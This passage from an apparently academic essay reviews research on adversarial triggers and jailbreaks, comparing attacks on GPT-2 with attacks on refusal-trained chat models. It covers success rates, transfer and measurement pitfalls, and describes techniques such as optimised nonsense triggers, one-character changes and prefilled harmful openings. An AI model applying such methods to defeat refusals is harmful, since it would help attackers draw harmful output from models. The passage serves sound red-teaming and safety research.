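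In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested whether a nonsense prompt can produce the same distribution of outputs as a normal one. They gave 100 ordinary requests to Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and collected 100 answers to each. They then searched for a string that made those answers likely, and compared it with a readable request that GPT-4 had written after seeing the same answers. When the search started from GPT-4's request, the garbled string it produced matched the original request's outputs more closely than GPT-4's did in 92% of cases. When it started from arbitrary tokens, the two did about equally well. So a string that no person would write can affect a model in nearly the same way as a normal request.

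*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) provides the most important evidence on the other side. The study compared human and machine-found prompts that ask two OPT models for facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. The machine-found prompts were extremely unlikely as text, with a perplexity of about 41,000 for the smaller model, compared with 600 for the human prompts. The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different units in the models, even though they asked for the same facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same kind, but never above 26 for prompts of different kinds.

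Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have accidentally developed a separate way of processing unnatural language. If so, the response to a nonsense trigger may not come from the process that predicts ordinary text, which is roughly what the malfunction reply claims. Even so, machine-found prompts in this experiment led the smaller model to the correct fact 43% of the time, compared with 30% for human prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search selected prompts that produced correct facts, but it shows that a string far outside the corpus can still lead to accurate output. The overlap between the two kinds of prompt was also somewhat higher in the larger model.

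Together, these studies make it more likely than not that the racist trigger selects something GPT-2 learned. But they don't test toxic text, and in most of them the researchers chose the output in advance, so they don't show how often a good predictor would have produced that output.

### How to separate the two explanations

A better experiment would compare what GPT-2 writes after the trigger with what it writes after real hostile text. Researchers could prompt GPT-2 with the openings of racist web pages, including some openings that end with the same word as the trigger. The documents that Gehman and colleagues traced to banned forums would be one source. Comparing GPT-2's output with the pages' own text would be unfair, because GPT-2's writing differs from human writing even after a normal prompt.

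The measure that Melamed and colleagues used, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would work here. It is the average, over texts d that the model writes after the trigger, of

log P(d | trigger) − log P(d | opening)

The result is zero if the trigger and the opening lead to identical distributions. If the trigger is about as far from racist openings as they are from one another, it behaves like another racist opening. If it is much further from all of them, and the output resembles no other kind of web text either, that would be evidence of a malfunction. The researchers should sample from GPT-2's full distribution rather than choosing each token from the ten most likely, as Wallace and colleagues did, because that restriction could exaggerate a small preference for hostile text.

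This comparison would test the content of the output but not its frequency. To test frequency, researchers need to know how much more likely the trigger is in hostile text than elsewhere. They could train one copy of GPT-2 further on hostile pages and another on ordinary ones, then divide the probability the first copy gives the trigger by the probability the second gives it. Wolf and colleagues used pairs of models like this to classify statements by behaviour, typically with over 95% accuracy. A ratio near 1 would be strong evidence against the hidden-context explanation. A ratio in the hundreds would support it, although both copies would inherit GPT-2's way of extrapolating. Counting how often the trigger's words and fragments occur in each kind of text would be a useful independent check.

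Finally, researchers could search the corpus for the strings that most resemble the trigger, including lists of tags and other junk, and read what comes after them. Deciding which strings are similar enough would take some judgement. But if racist text followed about half of them, GPT-2's response to the trigger would be a reasonable prediction. If it followed only 2%, the response would be an error by the standard of next-token prediction, and the objection would fail for this trigger.

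## The same attacks on models with and without refusal training

Even a complete explanation of how a trigger works on GPT-2 wouldn't show whether similar searches work on models trained to refuse. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running ARCA and GBDA, two of the search programs described earlier, on GPT-2 and two newer models. With the attack text in its best position, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% of the time on Vicuna, the only one of the three with safety training. The models differ in other ways too, and ARCA often misses working prompts that exist, so these results don't establish that safety training blocks most of these attacks.

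### Two searches on three models

Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of dialogues between a person and an assistant, and cut each one off after a random number of turns. For each conversation, they chose a toxic phrase of one to three tokens from the list that Jones and colleagues used. The search could insert up to 30 tokens in the user's message, before or after the question. The attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

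The conversations used a chat format with markers that show whose turn it is. A chatbot's software inserts these markers, so an attacker can't remove them. The marker that opens the assistant's turn always came between the attack text and the reply. In ARCA's original tests, the output came directly after the attack text, which makes the attack easier.

| Model | Safety training | ARCA, text before question | ARCA, text after question | GBDA, text before question | GBDA, text after question |
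|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning on example conversations | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The margins of error range from 1 to 6 points. A polite conversation is very unlikely to lead to one particular insult by itself, so the baseline rates were probably close to zero, and the lift is about the same as the success rate.

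Carlini and colleagues call both searches largely ineffective in this setting and attribute this to the marker. That explanation may fit the newer models, but ARCA's 84% on GPT-2 is well above the "under 40%" they cite for its original tests. The extra tokens probably helped, because the original prompts had only two to eight tokens. The new test was also more lenient, since the phrase could appear anywhere in the reply. This led to fewer than ten doubtful successes, such as a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then called it a joke.

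### What else differs between the models

GPT-2 is older and much smaller than the other two models, was trained on a different corpus, and splits text into tokens differently. Any of these differences could affect how easily a search succeeds, so the gap between 84% and 8% can't measure the effect of safety training alone.

LLaMA and Vicuna are a better pair, because Vicuna is LLaMA with further training. With the attack text after the question, ARCA's success rate was 53 points lower on Vicuna than on LLaMA. However, moving the text before the question lowered the rate on LLaMA by 59 points, and ARCA then did slightly better on Vicuna than on LLaMA. This doesn't rule out a protective effect of safety training, since the attack succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA in that position. But the position of the text can matter as much as the choice of model.

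Vicuna's further training also taught it the chat format, using many conversations in which a helpful answer follows the assistant's marker. This makes a helpful answer very likely after the marker, and attack text has to overcome that. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaMA as trained to chat but not aligned, which may be a mistake, because Meta's original LLaMA was a base model. For a base model, the markers are just more text and may do little to make a polite answer likely. Chat training could therefore lower the success rate even if the training data contained no refusals.

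*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) illustrates how much the format can matter. In one comparison, attacks on the same Vicuna model succeeded 21% of the time when the prompt used the model's instruction template and 0.9% of the time when it didn't.

The task that Carlini and colleagues set also had little to do with refusal, because the conversations were harmless. The attacker tried to make Vicuna include a particular insult in its answer to an ordinary question. This isn't a jailbreak by the strict definition in *Addition by Subtraction*, because there was no harmful request. The experiment measures how well a model keeps replying normally when someone interferes with the prompt. Refusal training might improve this, but so might any training on polite conversations.

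To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same conversations in the same format, removing every refusal from one copy's data. They could then run the same search on both. Carlini and colleagues instead wanted to find out whether existing attacks were good enough to test safety training at all.

### Looking for prompts known to exist

ARCA could have failed on Vicuna because few suitable prompts exist, or because it missed them. The brute-force test mentioned earlier, in which ARCA solved only 11.1% of tasks with known solutions, helps distinguish between these explanations.

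Carlini and colleagues built the tasks from passages after which GPT-2 nearly always writes the same token. For example, the token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama". But if the earlier text opens a square bracket just before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. To find such exceptions, the researchers placed up to a million short strings in front of each passage and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They kept tokens with a probability of about one in a million, then tested whether each search could find a string that produced the chosen token.

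ARCA solved 11.1% of the tasks, rising to 14.6% with twice as many tokens, 25.8% with five times as many and 30.6% with ten times as many. GBDA's rate rose from 3.1% to 9.5%. Every task had a solution, so every failure was due to the search method.

To see what this means for Vicuna, suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some prompt would make Vicuna write a particular insult, and that ARCA finds such prompts 11.1% of the time. After ARCA fails, the chance that a prompt exists is

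(0.5 × 0.889) / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

so we have learned very little. Even with the higher detection rate of 30.6%, the answer is 0.41.

These detection rates may understate how well the searches work on toxic phrases. The test tasks were chosen to have few solutions, whereas ARCA found prompts for most of the toxic phrases on GPT-2, which suggests that many prompts worked for each phrase. The researchers ran the tasks only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute. But GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models for both searches in both positions, so there is no reason to expect fewer misses on Vicuna. The 8% is therefore a lower limit on Vicuna's vulnerability, and the true figure could be much higher.

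Carlini and colleagues found stronger evidence of this with images. Mini GPT-4, an open model that accepts pictures, contains a copy of Vicuna with its weights unchanged. It converts a picture into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens, and passes them to Vicuna. Given an optimised picture instead of attack text, Mini GPT-4 wrote the chosen toxic phrase in every test, as did two similar models. Pictures are much easier to optimise than text because a program can adjust each pixel slightly, while it has to swap whole tokens. So some inputs do make Vicuna write these phrases, although this doesn't prove that any of them correspond to text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would also succeed.

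### A stronger search

Zou and colleagues soon produced one, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They adapted the method Wallace and colleagues had used on GPT-2 to search for triggers that made chat models comply with harmful requests. Unlike ARCA's results on Vicuna, their successes were jailbreaks in the strict sense. The triggers worked on Vicuna and several other open models, and some triggers found on open models also worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights are secret.

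This supports the conjecture, but the two experiments differ in what counted as success as well as in the quality of the search. ARCA had to make Vicuna write one chosen phrase in a harmless conversation. Zou and colleagues could count any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so far more outputs qualified.

It was less clear how well the new triggers would work on models other than those used to find them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open chat models, none of them a base model. Six had preference training for safety (two versions each of Gemma, Llama 2 Chat and Starling). The other seven, including Vicuna, were trained on example answers without preference training for safety.

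Meade and colleagues used 25 harmful requests and spent up to 24 hours searching for each trigger. They used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the replies. Because some models answer many harmful requests without any trigger, they report lift, the increase in success rate with the trigger, instead of raw success. They set negative lifts to zero, which is a small flaw because a trigger can also make a model safer. In one comparison in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Vicuna gave harmful output 9% of the time with attack text and 27% without it.

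Triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco, the source models that Zou and colleagues recommended, had an average lift close to zero on all six preference-trained models. They worked inconsistently on the others, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. Two other search methods gave similar results. Triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

The preference-trained models were also hard to attack directly. Three triggers found by searching on Llama 2 13B Chat gave an average lift of only 4 points. Two of them elicited nothing harmful, so the third must have worked on about 3 of the 25 requests.

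These results are consistent with those of Zou and colleagues. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the original settings, they got similar success rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The conclusions differ mainly because the newer study includes more models with preference training. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable triggers for those models, not that none exist.

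### Refusing plain requests and resisting triggers

Meade and colleagues also tested models that had learned to refuse by imitating other models' answers. For example, they trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat, a preference-trained model. The copy refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as preference-trained models did. But after only 100 steps of the search, triggers had a lift of at least 40 points on the copy and none on Llama 2 7B Chat. Since both models started from the same base, differences in size or original corpus can't explain this. Learning to refuse plain harmful requests doesn't seem to be enough to make a model resist triggers.

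Triggers for the fine-tuned models also worked on harmful requests that the search hadn't used, including requests on quite different subjects. This suggests that the triggers weakened refusal in general, rather than just making a few answers more likely.

In a more controlled comparison from the same study, preference training made little difference. Meade and colleagues trained a small 1.3B model on one dataset in two ways, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a form of preference training. Both versions gave way to triggers about equally fast and to a similar extent. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference training to work well. Alternatively, large developers' models may resist triggers because of other safety work, such as extensive testing by people who try to make them misbehave, which several of the preference-trained models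 had gone through.

### Baseline and lift in one table

Reporting lift can change which attack looks most impressive. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 100 harmful requests, with and without a one-character change to the input. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". They read 80 replies themselves and agreed with this rule on 74.

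The table gives half of their results. The last column is the lift divided by the share of requests that the model originally refused. This calculation assumes that the change never made a model refuse a request it had previously answered.

| Model | Baseline rate | Rate after the change | Lift | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% | 97 points | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% | 64 points | 100% |
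| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% | 54 points | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% | 37 points | 47% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% | 11 points | 41% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% | 6 points | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The change affected Vicuna-7B far more than Falcon-7B, even though the success rate was nearly as high on Falcon. Vicuna refused nearly every harmful request before the change and none after it. Falcon answered 73% without the change and 84% with it, so the change explains at most a small part of Falcon's success rate. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, the 95% interval for Falcon's increase is roughly 0 to 22 points, so the change may have had no effect on Falcon.

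Lift also has a weakness, because a model with a high baseline has little room to get worse. Falcon's rate could have risen by at most 27 points. Falcon lost about 41% of its refusals, close to Mistral's 47%, although Mistral's lift was more than three times as large. It is best to report both the baseline and the success rate, so that readers can calculate either lift or the share of refusals lost.

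This ceiling is an even bigger problem for base models. GPT-2 would rarely answer a harmful request with a refusal phrase, so by this test its baseline would be close to 100% and no attack could raise it much. Its replies might still be harmless, for example if it continued the request with a list of similar questions. A researcher comparing GPT-2 with a chatbot therefore has to judge the content of the replies, not just check for refusals.

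The table can't be used to compare base and refusal-trained models. The paper's preprint, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), links to the model files, which show that "Falcon-7B" is the instruction-tuned version. Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral, MPT and the Llama 2 model are also chat or instruction-tuned versions.

Only the links for Llama-7B and Llama-3-8B lead to base models, and their baselines of 1% and 0% are hard to believe. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, a 1% baseline means that Llama-7B wrote a refusal phrase in 99 of 100 replies, which would be extraordinary for a base model from early 2023. Lin and colleagues may have tested different files from the ones they linked to. Their list of refusal phrases also includes "As an", which is common in ordinary sentences, but this seems unlikely to account for 99 replies.

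### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

Baseline rates also depend on how many replies the researchers examine per request. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely next token, so each request has only one reply. The model may still assign substantial probability to other, harmful replies. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated this probability for four instruction-tuned models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful reply to any plain request.

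The quantity they wanted to measure is

H = the sum of p(y | x) over all harmful continuations y

where x is the request and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the continuation. Adding up every possible continuation would take far too long. The researchers instead followed at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, which leaves no more than 256 continuations. Another language model judged which of these were harmful.

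| Model | Greedy success rate | Probability of the harmful continuations found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |

Mistral is about a hundred times as likely as Llama to give a harmful reply. If every request had the same probability of a harmful reply, ten random replies from Mistral would include at least one harmful reply about 91% of the time, compared with 2% for Llama. The real figure for Mistral would be lower if a few requests account for most of the probability. Even so, the models differ greatly in a way that a single greedy reply doesn't show.

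The exact probabilities are less reliable. Eight tokens are only about six words, so the judge often has to guess from an opening whether the full reply would be harmful. The method also ignores unlikely tokens, even though they could lead to harmful text. Kapoor and colleagues checked their estimates by drawing 100 full replies to each of 540 altered prompts and having a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the estimates and the observed rates ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. The estimates are therefore useful for finding riskier prompts, but not for measuring risk precisely.

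Even the 0% figure depends on the test. The same version of Mistral complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal*, which used different requests and judges.

These results fit the view that safety training makes harmful text less likely but doesn't eliminate it. They also make the contrast with GPT-2 less absolute, because a refusal-trained model can have a baseline above zero too.

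### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is only meaningful if they estimate comparable quantities and if each is an accurate measurement. In one study they examined, the researchers reported that their own attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while the search from Zou and colleagues succeeded on 31%. But they used the best of 392 replies for their own attack and a single reply for the other. If a model has just a 1% chance of complying on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

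1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so the two percentages can't establish which attack is better.

Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues used 18 jailbreak templates and found that three of their four models gave at least one harmful reply to every request. With 100 samples per template, each request apparently had 1,800 chances to succeed. A model that gives a harmful reply with probability 0.002 on each try would give at least one over 1,800 tries about 97% of the time. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence of how effective the templates are.

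Judges' mistakes can also distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that attacks on two models really succeed half of the time. On the first model's replies, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the other's, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

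Nonsense triggers can confuse a model and lead to incoherent replies. Chouldechova and colleagues note that common judges sometimes count such replies as successful jailbreaks, and they recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each attack. Otherwise, a nonsense trigger could seem better than a readable prompt just because the judge makes more mistakes on the replies it produces.

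The results for GPT-2 and for chat models use the same word, "success", for quite different things:

| Result | What the percentage counts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 63% for GPT-2 (Wallace and colleagues) | Random samples after one fixed trigger | Researchers consider the text explicitly racist |
| 84% for GPT-2 and 8% for Vicuna (Carlini and colleagues) | Chosen toxic phrases that the search tries to elicit | The phrase appears in the reply |
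| 100% for Vicuna-7B (Lin and colleagues) | Harmful requests, with one reply to each | The reply contains no refusal phrase |
| 4 points for Llama 2 13B Chat (Meade and colleagues) | Harmful requests, after subtracting the baseline | A classifier considers the reply harmful |

Only the 84% and the 8% are directly comparable, because Carlini and colleagues used the same kinds of conversation, the same targets and the same rule for both models. They are a fair comparison of how often ARCA succeeded, but treating the difference as the effect of refusal training is misleading. The two Vicuna figures don't conflict, because making a chatbot answer a harmful request is a different task from making it write a chosen insult.

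### What carries over from GPT-2

A search that fails on GPT-2 when a working prompt exists is weak, and its failure on a refusal-trained model is no evidence that the model is safe. GBDA, for example, solved 3.1% of the tasks with known solutions and elicited at most 16% of the toxic phrases on GPT-2, so we learn almost nothing about Vicuna from GBDA's 0–1% success rate on it. Researchers can use GPT-2 to check their tools whether or not its toxic output is a fault, because the model only has to be an easy target.

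A search that succeeds on GPT-2 has passed that easy test, but this doesn't show that it can overcome refusal training. ARCA did well on GPT-2 and badly on Vicuna, a later model, though we can't tell how much of the difference comes from safety training.

The search methods have carried over to chat models better than the triggers have. Zou and colleagues adapted the 2019 method to attack chat models, so the GPT-2 experiments contributed to work on real jailbreaks. But there is little reason to expect the original racist trigger to work on a modern chatbot. It transferred from one size of GPT-2 to another, but those models were trained on the same corpus and had no refusal training. Triggers often fail to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, which are far more alike than GPT-2 and a current chatbot.

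Success rates carry over between models least of all. The 63% for the racist trigger doesn't estimate the rate for any refusal-trained model, and Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that even the rate for one refusal-trained model poorly predicts the rate for another. To show that a search defeats a model's refusals, researchers have to run it on that model, using harmful requests that the model reliably declines over repeated tries. They should also give the unaltered requests as many tries as the attack gets.

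## What refusal training adds, and whether base models lack it

The objection to calling the GPT-2 experiment an attack assumes that refusal training adds whatever a jailbreak breaks, and that base models lack it. The second assumption is common, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states outright that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". That is probably true of GPT-2, but researchers have since found base models that refuse about half of such requests.

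### Two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit

*Jailbroken* traces jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. A chatbot has competing objectives because its developers trained it to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these conflict. Some attackers, for example, ask the model to open its answer in an agreeable tone. The request looks harmless, but it makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree enthusiastically and then decline in the next sentence. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening in one attack with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. The attack seems to have relied on what GPT-4 had learned in pretraining about how text continues after an agreeable opening.

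Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety training covers much less varied text than pretraining. For instance, a model can learn to read an unusual encoding from web text, but its safety training may contain no refusals in that encoding. The model may then answer an encoded request that it would decline in plain English. Attacks based on these two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests the researchers tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading chatbots of 2023.

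Neither weakness can occur in GPT-2. It was trained only to predict text, so it has no safety objective that a prompt could set against prediction, and no safety training that could fail to generalise. According to the malfunction reply, GPT-2 fails to generalise in a different way, by extrapolating badly from its corpus to a nonsense string. But that would be a failure to predict text, whereas a jailbroken model predicts text well and fails only to refuse.

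*Jailbroken* also distinguishes jailbreaks from most earlier adversarial inputs, because a jailbreak brings out something the model can do, such as give accurate advice on vandalism, instead of causing an error. In this respect the racist trigger is closer to a jailbreak than to the word "championship", which made models misjudge pairs of sentences. This may be why later papers sometimes group the trigger with jailbreaks. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, cite Wallace and colleagues among researchers who jailbroke aligned models, although GPT-2 had no alignment training to overcome in 2019.

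### A change to the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model's replies begin. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies started with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then compared chat models with their base versions at each point in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At token k, this is

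KL(P_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

where x is the request and y is a harmful answer, which the researchers had obtained from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions are therefore fairly close to the base model's. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

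Qi and colleagues attribute this to the examples used in training. People who write sample refusals naturally decline at once, rather than starting a harmful answer and then changing their mind. In preference training, the model learns from its own replies, so if it soon learns to begin with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

The researchers also tried the reverse and gave a base model the beginning of a refusal. The table shows how often its output was harmful.

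| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests when no opening was supplied for the reply. Starting the base models' replies with a few words of refusal therefore made them almost as safe as the chat models. Base models can already continue a refusal, since people decline things in ordinary text. Safety training mainly makes the model start one.

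Developers can deepen the change. Qi and colleagues did so by adding training examples that start as harmful answers and turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a staged form of preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. A shallow change therefore comes from common training methods, and a future chatbot might differ from its base model throughout a reply.

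### Training GPT-2 against toxicity

Comparing GPT-2 with a chatbot means comparing two different models. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-2 itself against toxicity. They used GPT-2 medium, the larger of the two versions Wallace and colleagues had tested.

They first built 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic half of each pair in the normal way, and the researchers steered it towards abuse to get the toxic half. They then trained the model with a common form of preference training called direct preference optimisation. The loss for each pair is

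−log σ(β log [P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)] − β log [P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)])

where y₊ is the non-toxic continuation, y₋ is the toxic one, P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ is the probability under the original GPT-2. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favours the non-toxic text over the toxic text more strongly than the original did. Next-token training penalises a model for writing less abuse than its corpus contains, but this loss has no such penalty.

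The training taught GPT-2 to avoid toxic text without removing its ability to write it. On 1,199 of the prompts from Gehman and colleagues that most often lead to abuse, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model also became slightly worse at prediction, with its perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.7 to 23.3. But its individual weights barely changed. The parts of the network that promote toxic words were still there, and the prompts activated them less. When the researchers made a few of these parts respond more readily, the score went back up to 0.458.

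The trained model finished sentences with milder words rather than refusing. Even so, someone had deliberately trained it not to write toxic text. A trigger that made this version abusive would defeat a safety measure, while the same trigger on the original GPT-2 would not. The two versions have nearly identical weights, so whether a trigger defeats a safety measure can depend on a very small difference in weights. Lee and colleagues reversed the training by editing the model, which an outsider who controls only the prompt can't do. Running the racist trigger on both versions would be a cleaner test of what safety training protects against than comparing GPT-2 with Vicuna.

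### Does a jailbreak bring the base model back?

The theorems on eliciting bad behaviour treat a refusal-trained model as a base model whose harmful part has become less likely. If this is accurate, a jailbreak should recover what the base model would have written.

The usual training objective gives some support to this view. As Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, describe it, preference training maximises

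average of r(x, y) − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

where r(x, y) is a reward for giving the reply y to the prompt x, and P_ref is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises the model for moving away from P_ref. The best possible solution is

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the earlier model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time and declines 40% of the time. If declining has a reward of 1, complying has a reward of 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of declining by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model then complies about once in 15,000 tries. Every harmful reply has the same reward in this example, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. On the rare occasions when the trained model complies, it writes exactly what the earlier model would have written.

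Real training only approximates this idealised result, but the result fits the finding that chat and base models make similar predictions in the middle of a harmful answer. It also suggests that under mismatched generalisation, if training never affected the model's behaviour on a certain kind of prompt, the model should respond to those prompts much as it did before.

However, P_ref is usually already an assistant rather than a base model, because developers normally teach a model to follow instructions before refusal training. A jailbreak can remove the refusal and leave the rest of the chat training in place. This is probably why a jailbroken chatbot gives an organised answer, whereas a base model might continue a request with more requests, as if the text came from a forum.

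Evidence also suggests that some of the safety training stays active. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, a chat model's internal state increasingly marks it as harmful, although this shows clearly only at certain points in the text. The model can therefore be in a different state from its base version while writing similar words. Even the reversal in Lee and colleagues' experiment was incomplete. The toxicity score returned to its original level, but perplexity stayed at 23.3, above its original 21.7.

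So a jailbreak restores the harmful content more than it restores the base model. The content it elicits differs only in degree from what the GPT-2 trigger elicits, but only the jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal, which is a difference in kind.

### Base models that refuse

This last contrast holds only if base models don't refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested this by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harmful content.

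Later tests of other base models gave very different refusal rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts before chat training and 98% after. The table also includes Pythia, a base model trained on a public corpus, which a commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* tested.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 13% | Comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* |
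| Pythia 12B, with an introduction describing a polite assistant | 100% | Same comment |
| LLaMA 1 7B | About half | *Base LLMs refuse too* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |

*Base LLMs refuse too* notes that small edits to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes, which is a reason not to rely on the exact rates.

Studies of models' internals disagree about how much chat training reuses this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, in much the same way as chat models, and suggests that safety training connects this distinction to refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat training reinforced an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma but changed LLaMA 1 more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the internal basis of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B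 is quite different before and after chat training. The answer may vary between models.

### Where the refusals come from

Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* questioned whether Qwen and Gemma are base models in the usual sense. Qwen2's developers wrote that they had generated some of its pretraining text with earlier Qwen models and had included instructions with answers. Commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If developers remove harmful answers from a corpus but leave the refusals, a model trained on it will refuse more often.

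Both models also date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People have since posted a great deal of its output online, including its refusals. A base model that begins a reply with "As an AI" almost certainly learned the phrase from text written by or about a chatbot.

LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that refusals don't come only from chatbot text. Its web data predates ChatGPT, and its other sources, such as books and computer code, made up less than 10% of the corpus and probably contained few chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were usually short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from Vicuna, its chat version. It also sometimes just repeated the request, so it wasn't a very capable assistant.

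The Llama 2 base model provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Its training data ends in September 2022, and in the test by Qi and colleagues, about 31% of its replies were harmless even with no refusal supplied. Harmless replies could be nonsense, but *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that some were refusals, citing correspondence with a member of Qi's team.

Pythia's results suggest that a base model predicts what a character in a document would say, and that the prompt determines who the character is. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around a request, Pythia refused 13% of the time. With a short introduction describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every request, though often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. One commenter pointed out that assistants in ordinary writing often decline to do harmful things, and another that a base model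 would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

The same explanation may apply to Lin and colleagues' report that Llama-7B, apparently a base model, used a refusal phrase in 99 of 100 replies. That rate is less surprising if their prompts included an introduction like the one used with Pythia.

A refusal by a base model is therefore compatible with the objection's second premise, that the model's only specification is to match its corpus. Pythia's refusals may be good predictions of what a polite assistant would say. But they contradict the simpler claim that base models have no safety behaviour. It is also risky to treat a change in refusals as evidence of an attack. Deleting the introduction, which describes a polite assistant, cuts Pythia's refusal rate by 87 percentage points. Researchers would consider a jailbreak with that effect on a chatbot extremely successful, but nobody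 would call this deletion an attack.

### Putting safety into the corpus

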